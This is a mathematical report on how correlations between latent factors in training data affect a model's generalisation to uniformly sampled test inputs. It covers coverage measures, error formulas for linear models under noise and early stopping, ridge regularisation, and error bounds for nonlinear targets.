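# How correlated training inputs limit generalisation to uniformly sampled test inputs

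## Latent factors, correlation and coverage of the input space

Standard guarantees of a machine-learning model's accuracy assume that the training and test inputs come from the same probability distribution, but in practice they often do not. In one common mismatch, two properties of the inputs rise and fall together throughout the training data, while the test set contains every combination of them equally often. The training data then contain few or no examples of some combinations, and may not determine what the model does with them.

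*On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager et al., 2020) illustrates the problem with images of people. Foot length and height correlate strongly in real populations, but we can imagine one changing without the other. A model trained only on images with this correlation may encode both in a single "size" variable. This does little harm on new images with the same correlation, but the model can fail badly on images of tall people with small feet.

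Experiments disagree on how fast generalisation worsens as the correlation approaches its maximum. Some show a steady decline, while others show almost no loss until the correlation is close to its maximum. This is partly because two training sets with the same correlation can cover very different parts of the input space.

### From factors to inputs

A latent factor is an underlying quantity that varies across inputs, whether or not the model receives it directly. For example, *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (Sethi, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses images of 64 × 64 pixels that each show one circle, which varies in size and horizontal position. The radius ranges from 5 to 20 pixels. If we rescale both factors to run from 0 to 1, every possible image corresponds to one point in the unit square, with z1 running from the smallest circle to the largest and z2 from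 the far left to the far right.

A rendering program turns the two numbers into several thousand pixel values. Theory usually requires this map from factors to inputs to be injective, meaning that different factor settings never produce the same input. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-Task Learning* (Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel, 2024) assumes this in its theorems and uses a fixed, randomly initialised neural network as the map in its experiments. This requirement does not always hold. *Compositional Generalization from First Principles* (Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues, 2023) studies images of two shapes in which the front shape can hide the one behind it, and the pixels then contain no information about the hidden shape's size or colour.

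Some models infer the factors from an image. The diffusion models of Sethi and colleagues do the reverse. They take the requested size and position as numbers and generate an image by removing noise step by step. The geometry is the same in both cases because the training set is a cloud of points in the unit square.

The training distribution assigns a joint density p(z1, z2) to each point of the square. The marginal distribution of a factor is its distribution ignoring the other factor. When the factors are independent, the joint density is the product of the two marginal densities. The correlation strength ρ is the covariance of the factors divided by the product of their standard deviations. For positively related factors, it ranges from 0 (uncorrelated) to 1 (each determines the other). For example, ρ is positive if large circles tend to appear on the right of the training images.

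A uniform test distribution has density 1 at every point of the square. Wiedemer and colleagues test this way over all combinations of factor values, as do Vafidis and colleagues. A region that fills half the square therefore carries half the weight in the test score, even if it holds only one in a thousand training images. The density ratio, which is the test density divided by the training density p, measures this imbalance at each point and here equals 1/p.

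Träuble and colleagues give several reasons to want uniform performance even though real-world data are correlated. Correlations differ between populations, so a model that relies on those in its training set may fail when it is applied to people of another age or sex. They also want models that can vary one factor while holding the others fixed, and that keep sensitive attributes such as sex from leaking into other variables.

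### Support, density and two kinds of novelty

Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support*, define the support of a distribution as the set of points where its density is above zero, which here means the factor combinations that can occur. They call a support factorized when it contains every combination of the values that the factors take individually. Independent factors always have a factorized support, and correlated factors can have one too if even rare combinations, such as their example of a cow on sand, remain possible. In this report, coverage means both how much of the test space the training data reach and how densely they cover it. Sethi and colleagues use the word only for the share of combinations that appear in training, and count the images per combination separately.

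A test input can be new because it combines factor values that occurred separately in training but never together, or because it has a value outside the training range of a single factor. Suppose the training images contain small circles and circles at the far right, but never a small circle at the far right. Drawing or recognising one requires recombination. If the training radii stopped at 20 pixels, a circle with a radius of 25 pixels requires extrapolation. This narrow sense of extrapolation separates the two cases, whereas the broad sense covers any point outside the training support and so may include the small circle at the far right.

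Sethi and colleagues trained models on 75% of the combinations in a grid of circle positions and sizes. On the held-out combinations, the models placed the circle correctly every time and got its size right in 99.7% of samples. When the requested size was outside the trained range, size accuracy fell to 21.8%. When the position was outside the trained range, position accuracy fell to 3.7% and size accuracy to 8.9%, even though the requested sizes were familiar. These results are encouraging for recombination, but only up to a point, because the held-out combinations were chosen at random and most of them probably had trained neighbours close by, whereas correlation removes whole blocks of combinations at the corners of the square.

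Other fields make the same distinction under other names. *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (2021) has separate test sets for "composition", for unseen values inside a factor's range, and for values beyond it. In ecology, *Here be dragons* (Mesgaran, Cousens and Webber, 2014) presents a tool that distinguishes novel ranges from novel combinations when a model of a species' habitat is applied to new territory. In a test on an Australian shrub, 10,785 locations worldwide lay within the reference range on every climate variable and would have passed a check of one variable at a time, but 6,617 of them broke the correlations between those variables.

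Some authors instead define extrapolation as prediction outside the convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains the training points. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) uses this definition and concludes that data with many intrinsic dimensions require extrapolation even when the training and test distributions match. The convex hull is therefore a poor dividing line here, since nearly every test image would fall outside it.

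### The same correlation with different coverage

The most obvious way to raise ρ is to sample the training points uniformly from a band around the diagonal of the square, where size and position differ by less than w (|z1 − z2| < w). The band leaves out two right-angled triangles with legs of length 1 − w. Their total area is (1 − w)², so the band covers a fraction 1 − (1 − w)² of the square.

| Half-width w | Correlation ρ | Share of the square covered |
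|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | about 0.80 | 51% |
| 0.12 | about 0.97 | 23% |
| 0.05 | about 0.995 | 10% |

The band shrinks along the minor direction, the direction in factor space in which the training data vary least. For two positively correlated factors, this is the direction of their difference. When w is small, 1 − ρ is close to 2w² and the covered share is close to 2w, so coverage is roughly the square root of 2(1 − ρ). Between the first and last rows of the table, 1 − ρ shrinks by a factor of 40, but coverage shrinks only by a factor of five. Each factor still takes its full range of values as the band narrows, though values near the two ends become somewhat less common than those in the middle.

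A mixture raises ρ without confining all the points to a band. A share 1 − ε of the training points is spread evenly along the diagonal z1 = z2, and the remaining share ε is drawn uniformly from the whole square. Both groups have uniform marginals with variance 1/12. The diagonal points contribute a covariance of (1 − ε)/12 and the uniform points contribute none, so ρ = 1 − ε. At ρ = 0.97, 3% of the points are scattered over the square. In a training set of 10,000 images, that is 300 points, and about 230 of them fall outside the band with w = 0.12, where the first method puts none.

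With 300 scattered points, a typical test point is about 0.03 from the nearest one. But the corner that represents the smallest circle at the far right is 0.62 from the band, which is most of its distance to the diagonal.

Two published measures of coverage rank these training sets in opposite orders. Roth and colleagues use the Hausdorff distance, which here is the largest distance from any combination of individually possible values to the nearest combination in the support. Yang, Azadkia and Wang (2025), in *Coverage correlation*, convert n data points to ranks, centre a square of area 1/n on each, and measure the area left uncovered. They then rescale this area so that, in large samples, independent variables score 0 and variables confined to a set of zero area, such as a curve, score 1.

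| At ρ = 0.97 | Band (w = 0.12) | Mixture (ε = 0.03) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the square in the support | 23% | 100% |
| Density ratio at the corner (0, 1) | infinite | 33 |
| Hausdorff distance to full support | 0.62 | 0 |
| Coverage correlation, large-sample value | about 0.63 | about 0.95 |

On the first three rows, the mixture is clearly the better training set. On the last it looks much worse, because 97% of its small squares lie along the diagonal and the rest can cover only 3% of the area. The measures disagree because the Hausdorff distance depends on the support and ignores how thin the data are, whereas the coefficient of Yang and colleagues depends on how most of the probability is concentrated. Which of them better predicts test error should depend on the task, since a few hundred scattered points can determine a smooth rule across the square, but not one with fine detail.

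Low correlation does not guarantee coverage either. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) considers training data in which only one variable is active at a time, as when each patient in a trial receives a single drug, and test data in which several are active together. If each variable ranges symmetrically around zero, ρ is 0, yet the training points lie on two crossing lines and cover none of the area between them. *Correlation and Dependence in Risk Management* (Embrechts, McNeil and Straumann, 1999) gives a more general warning for finance. Linear correlation is a natural measure of dependence for normal distributions and the wider elliptical family, whose density contours are ellipses, and the common fallacies come from assuming that its properties hold for other distributions.

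### Full support with almost no data

Even within the elliptical family, where ρ does describe the shape of the data, a distribution with full support can leave parts of the input space almost unsampled. If the two factors are jointly Gaussian, each with mean 0 and variance 1, their joint density is positive everywhere in the plane for any ρ below 1. The density at the point (a, −a), relative to the density at the centre, is exp(−a²/(1 − ρ)). With a = 1, this equals 0.37 when the factors are uncorrelated, 0.007 at ρ = 0.8, and about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ at ρ = 0.97.

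Each coordinate of the point (1, −1) lies just one standard deviation from its mean, so neither value is unusual on its own. The point (1, 1) has a relative density of 0.60 at the same correlation. The Mahalanobis distance, on which Mesgaran and colleagues base their tool, accounts for the correlation when measuring distance from the mean. At ρ = 0.97, it is 1.0 for (1, 1) and 8.2 for (1, −1). A training set of a billion points would have roughly a one in six million chance of containing any point whose first factor exceeds the second by 2 or more.

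Statisticians who estimate treatment effects call this gap between "possible" and "present" the problem of overlap. *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two versions of the requirement. Population overlap requires only that every kind of person has some chance of receiving the treatment and some chance of not receiving it. Strict overlap requires those chances to stay above a fixed minimum, which amounts to bounding the density ratio between the treated and untreated groups. For a single Gaussian variable, strict overlap holds only if the two groups have identical distributions, because otherwise the ratio grows without limit in the tails. Testing uniformly over a finite square avoids the infinite tails, but the resulting bound may be too large to be useful. On the square from −1 to 1 on each axis, the ratio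 of test density to training density at the corner (1, −1) is around 10¹⁴ when ρ = 0.97.

Many experiments use a distribution between a hard band and a Gaussian. Träuble and colleagues sample two factors with probability proportional to exp(−(c1 − αc2)²/(2σ²)), where α matches the ranges of the factors and σ sets the width of the ridge. Every combination remains possible, but in their strongest setting, σ = 0.2 in normalised units, the density at the corners farthest from the ridge is about 4 × 10⁻⁶ of its value on the ridge. At σ = 0.7 it is 0.36. If the factors were continuous on the unit square, σ = 0.2 would correspond to a ρ of only about 0.77. A correlation described as strong in one study may therefore be mild by the standards of another, since the networks of Vafidis and colleagues generalised well up to ρ = 0.97.

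### More than two factors

Correlations that look harmless in pairs can empty most of the space when there are many factors. Take K Gaussian factors with unit variance, each pair of which has correlation ρ. The region that holds a given share of the data is an ellipsoid. It has one long axis, proportional to the square root of 1 + (K − 1)ρ, along which all factors rise together, and K − 1 short axes proportional to the square root of 1 − ρ. Relative to uncorrelated factors, the volume of the ellipsoid therefore shrinks to

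√[(1 − ρ)^(K−1) × (1 + (K − 1)ρ)].

At ρ = 0.5, this is 0.87 for two factors, a loss few people would notice on a scatter plot, but it falls to 0.10 for ten factors and 0.004 for twenty. At ρ = 0.97, it is 0.24 for two factors and about 4 × 10⁻⁷ for ten.

D'Amour and colleagues reach a related conclusion using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how easily data from one distribution can be told apart from data from another. The divergence is a sum of non-negative terms, one per variable. Strict overlap sets a fixed upper limit on this sum, so as the number of variables grows, the distinguishing information each one adds must on average shrink towards zero. The same divergence appears in the volume calculation, where the shrinkage factor equals e raised to minus the divergence between the correlated Gaussian and its uncorrelated counterpart.

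Finite data limit coverage even when factors are uncorrelated. Ten factors with ten values each have ten billion combinations, and Roth and colleagues accept that no dataset of realistic size will contain them all. Their method requires only that every pair of factors covers its own square. This compromise is practical but limited, since at ρ = 0.5 each pair keeps 87% of its typical area while the ten factors jointly keep 10% of their volume.

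### Perfect correlation

At exactly ρ = 1, the band, the mixture and the Gaussian no longer differ. In all three, the training data lie on the line z1 = z2, with no variation in the minor direction. Ord (2024), in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, argues that prediction away from such a line should have its own name. The affine hull of a set of points is the smallest flat space that contains them, such as a line or a plane. Ord uses "interpolation" for points inside the convex hull, "extrapolation" for points outside it but within the affine hull, and "hyperpolation" for points outside the affine hull. With ρ = 1, every test point off the diagonal therefore requires hyperpolation. If the two factors vary continuously with ρ = 0.999, no test point does, because any three training points that are not in line span the whole plane.

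Suppose a model must predict the size of the circle, and every training image has z1 = z2. Using size, using position, or averaging the two all give zero training error. On uniformly sampled test images, the size rule is still perfect, but the averaging rule has a mean squared error of 1/24 and the position rule has an error of 1/6, twice that of always predicting 0.5. No number of extra training images with z1 = z2 can distinguish the three rules, but a single accurately labelled image with z1 ≠ z2 can if they are the only candidates.

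In general, infinitely many functions agree with the data on the line and differ elsewhere. Ord responds that interpolation and extrapolation also lack unique answers, and that people choose among the possible answers using assumptions such as smoothness or simplicity. Such assumptions can also work off the line. Ord's example is the curve cos(√(x² + 400)), which looks arbitrary but is a slice through the circular ripple cos(r), taken 20 units from the centre. The ripple is simpler than the slice, which is a reason to guess it. A model trained at ρ = 1 relies on a preference of this kind for all its predictions away from the diagonal.

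## Linear models: the exact effect of correlation on test error

For a linear model with two inputs, short formulas give the test error at every value of the correlation ρ. By these formulas, as the correlation gets stronger, generalisation either declines gradually or stays level over a wide range and then collapses, depending on the amount of noise, data and training.

Rescale each factor to have mean 0 and variance 1, and suppose the target is a·z1 + b·z2. A linear model estimates the two coefficients from training data. Let S be its error in the sum a + b, and D its error in the difference a − b. If the factors have correlation ρ in the test data, the model's excess error, meaning its mean squared error beyond that of the true coefficients, is

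(1 + ρ)S²/2 + (1 − ρ)D²/2.

The S term comes from the direction in which both factors rise together, and the D term from the minor direction, in which one rises as the other falls. On data with ρ = 0.97, an error in D adds only 3% as much test error as it would on uncorrelated data. A model can therefore get D badly wrong and still score well on new data that resemble its training set.

*Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses the general form of this expression, in which the excess error depends on the test inputs only through their second moments (here, the averages of z1², z2² and z1z2). A linear model therefore has the same excess error on test inputs drawn uniformly from the square as on any others with uncorrelated factors of the same mean and variance.

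### Noisy labels

Suppose the inputs are exact but each training label contains random noise of variance σ². Ordinary least squares chooses the coefficients with the smallest squared error on the n training examples. In large samples, the expected value of S² is about 2σ²/(n(1 + ρ)), and that of D² is about 2σ²/(n(1 − ρ)). On the training distribution, the factors 1 + ρ and 1 − ρ cancel, which leaves an excess error of 2σ²/n at every ρ below 1. On uncorrelated test inputs nothing cancels, and the excess error is

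2σ²/(n(1 − ρ²)).

| ρ | 1/(1 − ρ²) | Uncorrelated examples that would do as well as 10,000 correlated ones |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 0.8 | 2.8 | 3,600 |
| 0.97 | 17 | 591 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 199 |
| 0.999 | 500 | 20 |

Statisticians call 1/(1 − ρ²) the variance inflation factor. With more than two predictors, ρ² becomes the share of one predictor's variance that the others explain. Van der Lubbe, Valderas and Kontopantelis (2026), in *The effect of collinearity and sample size on linear regression results*, simulated regressions with inflation factors from 1 to 50 and between 100 and 100,000 observations. At a factor of 50 (ρ = 0.99 for two predictors), estimates of a coefficient with a true value of 2 had a mean absolute error of 0.99 with 100 observations and 0.03 with 100,000. The formula predicts roughly 1.0 and 0.03. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value about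 95% of the time in every setting, because they widened along with the errors.

The shape of the curve therefore depends on sample size. For a target of variance 1 and label noise of variance 0.1, the excess test error with 100 examples is 0.002 at ρ = 0, 0.03 at 0.97, 0.1 at 0.99 and 1 at 0.999, where the model does no better than always predicting the mean. With 10,000 examples, it is only 0.01 at ρ = 0.999. Near ρ = 1, the excess error is close to σ²/(n(1 − ρ)), so with ten times as much data, 1 − ρ can be ten times smaller before the error reaches the same level.

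Many researchers respond to a high inflation factor by dropping one of the correlated predictors. Van der Lubbe and colleagues warn that this can bias the remaining coefficients. Without z2, the coefficient on z1 becomes a + ρb, and the resulting error is (1 − ρ²)b² on the training distribution but (1 + ρ²)b² on uncorrelated inputs. At ρ = 0.97, these are 0.06b² and 1.94b². Dropping the predictor therefore adds little error on held-out data from the training distribution, but on the uniform test it adds almost twice as much as setting b to zero while keeping a correct.

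Changing the estimator cannot, in general, remove variance inflation. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) studied maximum likelihood, which is the same as least squares when the label noise is Gaussian. They measure the difficulty of a shift using the Fisher information, a matrix that describes how precisely data determine a model's parameters. Their measure is the trace of the test information times the inverse of the training information, divided by n. For two factors and noise of variance 1, this is 2/(n(1 − ρ²)). They prove that, with enough data, no method can improve on maximum likelihood by more than a constant factor at every coefficient value near a given point. A method can do better if it has reliable prior knowledge of the coefficients.

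Their result needs no limit on the density ratio. In the earlier Gaussian example with ρ = 0.97, the ratio reached about 10¹⁴ at one corner, yet the average test error of least squares rises only 17-fold. In large samples, least squares also has almost the same test error whether it is trained on the band or the mixture compared earlier at ρ = 0.97, despite their very different coverage. In small samples the mixture is less dependable, because only about 3% of its points give any information about the difference between the coefficients.

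Coverage matters so little here because the target is linear, and coefficients that are accurate in one region are accurate everywhere. When the target is not linear, Ge and colleagues show that maximum likelihood can converge to the wrong coefficients for the test distribution, even with unlimited training data. Weighting each training example by its density ratio can correct this, but their guarantee requires the ratio to stay below a fixed limit. If the training inputs lie in a narrow band, weighting cannot make up for the missing examples outside it.

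### Slow learning in the minor direction

Even with perfect labels, a model may not train long enough to learn the difference between the coefficients. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) gives the exact path of gradient descent in the limit of very small steps. Suppose the coefficients start at zero and the training data have variance s in a given direction. After training time t (the number of steps times the step size), the model has learned a fraction 1 − exp(−ts) of the target's component in that direction. For two factors, s is 1 + ρ in the direction in which they rise together and 1 − ρ in the minor direction.

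At ρ = 0.97, the model therefore learns the minor direction 33 times more slowly than it would with uncorrelated factors, and 66 times more slowly than it learns the other direction in the same training run. Learning 95% of the minor component takes a training time of about 100, compared with 3 at ρ = 0.

Consider a target that depends only on the first factor, so that a = 1 and b = 0. Its variance is 1, split equally between the two directions. With noise-free labels and unlimited data, the error on uncorrelated inputs is

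½exp(−2(1 + ρ)t) + ½exp(−2(1 − ρ)t).

| ρ | t = 5 | t = 100 | t = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.97 | 0.37 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| 0.999 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

After a short run, test performance is well into its decline by ρ = 0.8, whereas after a long run it stays level past ρ = 0.99. The training error barely reveals that a run was too short. At ρ = 0.97 and t = 5, for example, the model explains 98.9% of the target's variance on the training distribution but only 63% on uncorrelated inputs.

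This failure comes from gradient descent rather than from missing information. If the labels are noise-free, solving the least-squares equations directly would recover both coefficients exactly at any ρ below 1. Gradient descent would learn the two directions equally fast if the inputs were the sum and difference of the factors, each rescaled to variance 1. Constructing those inputs requires access to the factors, which a model trained on images does not have.

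### Noisy inputs

More data reduces the effect of label noise, and more training compensates for slow gradient descent, but neither helps when the inputs themselves are noisy. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (Funke, Vicol et al., 2021) analyses a model that must recover two correlated Gaussian factors from one noisy measurement of each. The paper uses this example to motivate a training method based on conditional independence, which it also tests on images.

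Let the measurements be x1 = z1 + noise and x2 = z2 + noise, where the two noise terms are independent and have variance ν. The best linear predictor is easiest to find for the sum and the difference of the factors. The sum z1 + z2 has variance 2(1 + ρ), and its measurement contains noise of variance 2ν. The best estimate multiplies the measured sum by the signal's share of the total variance:

g₊ = (1 + ρ)/(1 + ρ + ν).

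By the same reasoning, the best estimate of z1 − z2 multiplies the measured difference by

g₋ = (1 − ρ)/(1 − ρ + ν).

The prediction for z1 is half the sum of the two estimates. It puts weight (g₊ + g₋)/2 on the measurement of z1 and (g₊ − g₋)/2 on the measurement of the other factor. With ρ = 0.8 and ν = 0.1, g₊ is 0.947 and g₋ is 0.667, so the weights are 0.81 and 0.14.

On uncorrelated test inputs with the same measurement noise, each direction has an error of (1 − g)² from shrinking the signal, plus g²ν from the noise that gets through. The errors are 0.093 for the sum direction and 0.156 for the minor direction, which average to 0.124, so the predictor explains 87.6% of the variance. On data with the training correlation, it explains 91.9%. Funke and colleagues report the same weights and scores. Their text gives the noise variance as 0.01, but their table matches 0.1. At 0.01, the score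 would be 99.0% with the training correlation and 98.9% without it.

The same formulas extend their example to other correlations and noise levels:

| Training ρ | ν = 0.1, tested at the training ρ | ν = 0.1, uncorrelated test | ν = 0.01, uncorrelated test | ν = 0.001, uncorrelated test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.9% | 90.9% | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| 0.8 | 91.9% | 87.6% | 98.9% | 99.9% |
| 0.97 | 94.1% | 65.5% | 96.1% | 99.9% |
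| 0.99 | 94.8% | 54.0% | 86.9% | 99.5% |
| 0.999 | 95.2% | 46.3% | 58.2% | 87.4% |
| 1 | 95.2% | 45.4% | 49.5% | 50.0% |

With ν = 0.1, the score on the training distribution rises with ρ while the score on the uncorrelated test falls by half. Both changes occur because, when the factors nearly always agree, a disagreement between the two measurements is more likely to be noise than signal, so the best predictor for the training distribution gives it less weight. At ρ = 0.97, this predictor maps the measurements (1, 1) to (0.95, 0.95), but (1, −1) to (0.23, −0.23). In the circle example, the model would predict a circle of nearly average size close to the centre when given a fairly large circle on the left.

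The collapse begins when 1 − ρ becomes comparable to the noise variance ν. With ν = 0.01, the score has fallen by only 0.3 percentage points when 1 − ρ is ten times ν, by 12 points when the two are equal, and by 41 points when 1 − ρ is a tenth of ν. Most of the loss therefore occurs as 1 − ρ shrinks from 10ν to ν/10. At ν = 0.1, this range runs from ρ = 0 to 0.99, so a plot against ρ shows a steady decline. At ν = 0.001, it runs from 0.99 to 0.9999, and the same plot shows a plateau and a sudden drop. An experiment that stopped at ρ = 0.97 would find almost no loss in the low-noise case and would not show how close the collapse was.

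The gap shrinks again when noise is large. Funke and colleagues found that performance dropped most for strong training correlations and intermediate noise. At ρ = 0.97, the formulas give a gap between the correlated and uncorrelated scores of less than 0.1 points for ν = 0.001, 29 points for ν = 0.1, 40 points for ν = 1 and 14 points for ν = 10. At ν = 10, the model explains little of the variance even on the training distribution, so its score has less room to fall.

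The noise need not affect both inputs. Econometricians have long known that noise in a predictor pulls its coefficient towards zero. The blog post *Classical Measurement Error* (2019) points out that the size of this bias depends on the noise variance relative to the part of the predictor's variance that the other predictors do not explain. For two factors, that part is 1 − ρ². Suppose the target equals z1, z1 is measured with noise of variance 0.1, and z2 is measured exactly. With uncorrelated factors and unlimited data, least squares gives z1 a coefficient of 0.91 and z2 a coefficient of 0. At ρ = 0.97, the coefficients are 0.37 for z1 and 0.61 for z2. Because z2 is measured without noise, it gets most of the weight despite having no effect on the target.

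### Perfect correlation

At ρ = 1, the target reduces to (a + b)z1 in every training example. The training data determine the sum of the coefficients but not their difference, so any pair of estimates with the correct sum fits perfectly.

The fitting method determines which pair of coefficients the model learns. The minimum-norm solution, which has the smallest sum of squared coefficients, gives each factor a coefficient of (a + b)/2. Gradient descent from zero reaches the same solution because its updates never change the difference between the coefficients. If the coefficients start at random values, their initial difference remains in the trained model.

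The even split has a coefficient error of (a − b)/2 on one factor and the opposite error on the other, so its error on uncorrelated inputs is

(a − b)²/2.

If a = b, the even split is correct and perfect correlation does not increase the test error. If only one factor affects the target, the test error is half the target's variance, as with the averaging rule in the circle example. If b = −a, the target is zero in every training example, and the test error equals the target's full variance.

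With exact inputs, noise-free labels and enough training, a linear model has zero test error at any ρ below 1 and an error of (a − b)²/2 at ρ = 1. Noise and limited training replace this discontinuity with a gradual rise in error over a range of correlations below 1.

### Ridge regularisation near the limit

Ridge regression adds a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared coefficients to the training error. In a direction where the training data have variance s, this multiplies the least-squares estimate by s/(s + λ). In the minor direction, the factor is (1 − ρ)/(1 − ρ + λ), which is g₋ with λ in place of ν.

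*Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (Bishop, 1995) explains this match. It shows that adding a small amount of random noise to a network's training inputs has the same effect as penalising the sensitivity of its output to those inputs, with the noise variance setting the strength of the penalty. For a linear model, the sensitivities are the coefficients, so the penalty is the ridge penalty and the equivalence is exact for any amount of noise. As ρ passes 1 − λ, the ridge solution moves from nearly correct coefficients towards the even split.

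Near ρ = 1, least squares estimates the difference between the coefficients from almost no variation, so label noise can make that estimate arbitrarily large. Ridge shrinks the estimate towards zero, which prevents the error from growing without limit. The following figures are for a target equal to z1, label noise of variance 1 and 1,000 training examples. They come from a formula for ridge error by Ali and colleagues, with the sample correlation treated as equal to ρ.

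| ρ | Test error of least squares | Test error of ridge, λ = 0.002 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 0.97 | 0.034 | 0.032 |
| 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 0.999 | 1.0 | 0.33 |
| 0.9999 | 10 | 0.48 |
| 1 | no unique solution | 0.50 |

Ridge makes little difference until the collapse is well under way, and then it holds the error near (a − b)²/2 but cannot recover the missing difference. Principal component regression discards low-variance directions altogether. If it keeps only the sum of the two factors, its error is at least (a − b)²/2 at every correlation, including those at which least squares would do well. Tang and colleagues nevertheless find that it can outperform ridge in models with more inputs than training examples. When test inputs vary strongly in minor directions, the error of ridge can shrink as slowly as 1/√n, whereas that of principal component regression shrinks as 1/n.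 Their guarantee requires the target to depend mainly on the high-variance directions, which for two factors means that a and b are nearly equal.

Stopping gradient descent early works much like ridge. Ali and colleagues match training time t to a penalty of λ = 1/t and prove that the expected squared error of the coefficients under gradient descent is at most 1.69 times that of ridge. For two factors of variance 1, this coefficient error is also the error on uncorrelated test inputs. Like a smaller penalty, longer training therefore moves the collapse closer to ρ = 1, but it also lets more label noise into the minor direction.

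Someone with only correlated data has to choose λ without seeing the uniform test. Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, show that this does no harm if the true coefficients are random with no preferred direction, because the best penalty on average is then the same for every test covariance. The two-factor example shows why. In a direction where the target has a component of size c, the best penalty is σ²/(nc²), whatever the variance of the training data there. A target equal to z1 has c² = ½ in both directions, so the best penalty is λ = 2σ²/n in both, however the test weights them. If a and b are nearly equal, the minor component is close to zero and the best penalty in that direction is much larger. Tuning on correlated data then tends to choose too small a λ, because errors in the minor direction hardly affect the score.

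Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, reach a seemingly less favourable conclusion. They consider inputs with a core feature that determines the label, such as a boat, and a spurious feature that only correlates with the label, such as a blue background. They measure reliance on the spurious feature by replacing the core feature with an unrelated one and computing the covariance between the model's output and the original label. Without a penalty, this covariance is zero on average. They prove that, with enough data relative to the number of inputs and suitably scaled core features, the penalty λ with the lowest error on the training distribution lies in a range where increasing λ still increases reliance on the spurious feature.

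The two results are compatible because reliance on the irrelevant factor z2 is only one part of the error. In the example above at ρ = 0.99, ridge gives z2 an average coefficient of 0.08. Least squares gives it an average coefficient of 0, but with a standard deviation of 0.22 across training sets. Ridge relies on z2 more consistently and still has the lower expected test error. For someone concerned about systematic bias, such as a model's dependence on a sensitive attribute, the lower total error may not justify that reliance.

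A ridge penalty can still be in effect when λ is zero. Bombari and Mondelli also analyse random-features models, which pass the inputs through a large layer of fixed random weights and a nonlinear function, then fit a linear output. When the layer is much larger than the training set, such a model makes nearly the same predictions as ridge regression on the original inputs with a positive penalty, even if the output layer has no penalty. The size of this hidden penalty depends on the nonlinear function. In their simulations, it was about 0.05 for the common tanh function, and the model relied on the spurious feature. For an almost linear function, it was about 0.005, and the reliance nearly vanished. They also trained two-layer neural networks on coloured digits and on photographs of boats and trucks, and found substantial reliance on the spurious feature with almost no explicit penalty.

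## Nonlinear models: what can be guaranteed outside the covered region

A linear model that is accurate in a narrow band of the square is accurate everywhere, but a nonlinear target can behave differently outside the band. Any guarantee for the rest of the square therefore requires an assumption about the target, and that assumption largely determines how the error bound changes with ρ. If the target is merely smooth, the bound rises steadily as ρ increases. If the target is a sum of one function per factor, the bound can stay small until ρ is very close to 1.

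### Density ratios and reweighting

Covariate shift occurs when the distribution of inputs changes between training and test but the relation between inputs and labels does not. Training on correlated factors and testing on a uniform distribution is an example, provided that a given size and position always have the same correct label. The classical remedy is importance weighting, which weights each training example by the ratio of its test density to its training density, so that the training loss equals the test loss on average.

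A limit on the density ratio gives a guarantee even without weighting. If the ratio never exceeds b, a model's test error is at most b times its error on the training distribution, a bound that Simchowitz, Ajay and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift*, treat as the standard one and set out to improve. (Error here means the mean squared difference from the true function, leaving out label noise.)

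In the mixture of diagonal and scattered points, the ratio is 1/ε everywhere off the diagonal, so at ε = 0.03 the bound multiplies the training error by 33. A uniform test almost never draws a point exactly on the diagonal, so weighting reduces the influence of the diagonal examples to zero. Of 10,000 training examples, only the 300 or so scattered ones have nonzero weight.

Weighting the training examples cannot help outside the band, because no training example lies there. *Towards Understanding Extrapolation* (Kong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that weighting methods assume the training support contains the test support, and that prediction outside the training support is ill-posed without some further assumption.

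### Smooth targets

The mildest useful assumption is that the target cannot change too fast. Pathak, Ma and Wainwright (2022), in *A new similarity measure for covariate shift with applications to nonparametric regression*, prove an error bound for one of the simplest nonlinear methods, the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, which averages the labels of all training points within a distance h of the test point. Suppose the target's slope never exceeds L, its absolute value never exceeds B, and the labels contain noise of variance σ². Then the expected test error is at most a constant times

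L²h² + (B² + σ²) × the average over test points x of 1/(n·P(x, h)),

where P(x, h) is the share of the training distribution within h of x. The product n·P(x, h) is the number of training points one expects to find near x. A large h brings in distant points whose labels may differ, which raises the L²h² term. A small h leaves few neighbours to average, which raises the other term.

If the density ratio is at most b, then under this bound n training examples are equivalent to about n/b examples from the test distribution. Pathak and colleagues note that no method can improve on the resulting rate. For the mixture, 10,000 training examples are again equivalent to about 300. With two factors and a target of limited slope, the error falls as 1/√n, so a density ratio of 33 raises the error about sixfold.

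For the band with half-width w = 0.12, the bound cannot shrink to zero as data accumulate. The corner (0, 1) has no training point within 0.62, so the average is infinite unless h exceeds 0.62, which keeps the L²h² term above 0.38L².

The trouble is not specific to local averaging. Imagine a learner who knows the target exactly throughout the band and finds that it is zero there. Let d be the distance from a point to the band. The functions L·d and −L·d both fit the data perfectly and both respect the slope limit. Whatever the learner predicts, its error on at least one of them is no smaller than L² times the mean of d², which under a uniform test is

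L²(1 − w)⁴/12.

The learner can also achieve this error by predicting, at each point, halfway between the highest and lowest values that the slope limit allows, so this is the smallest error that any method can guarantee.

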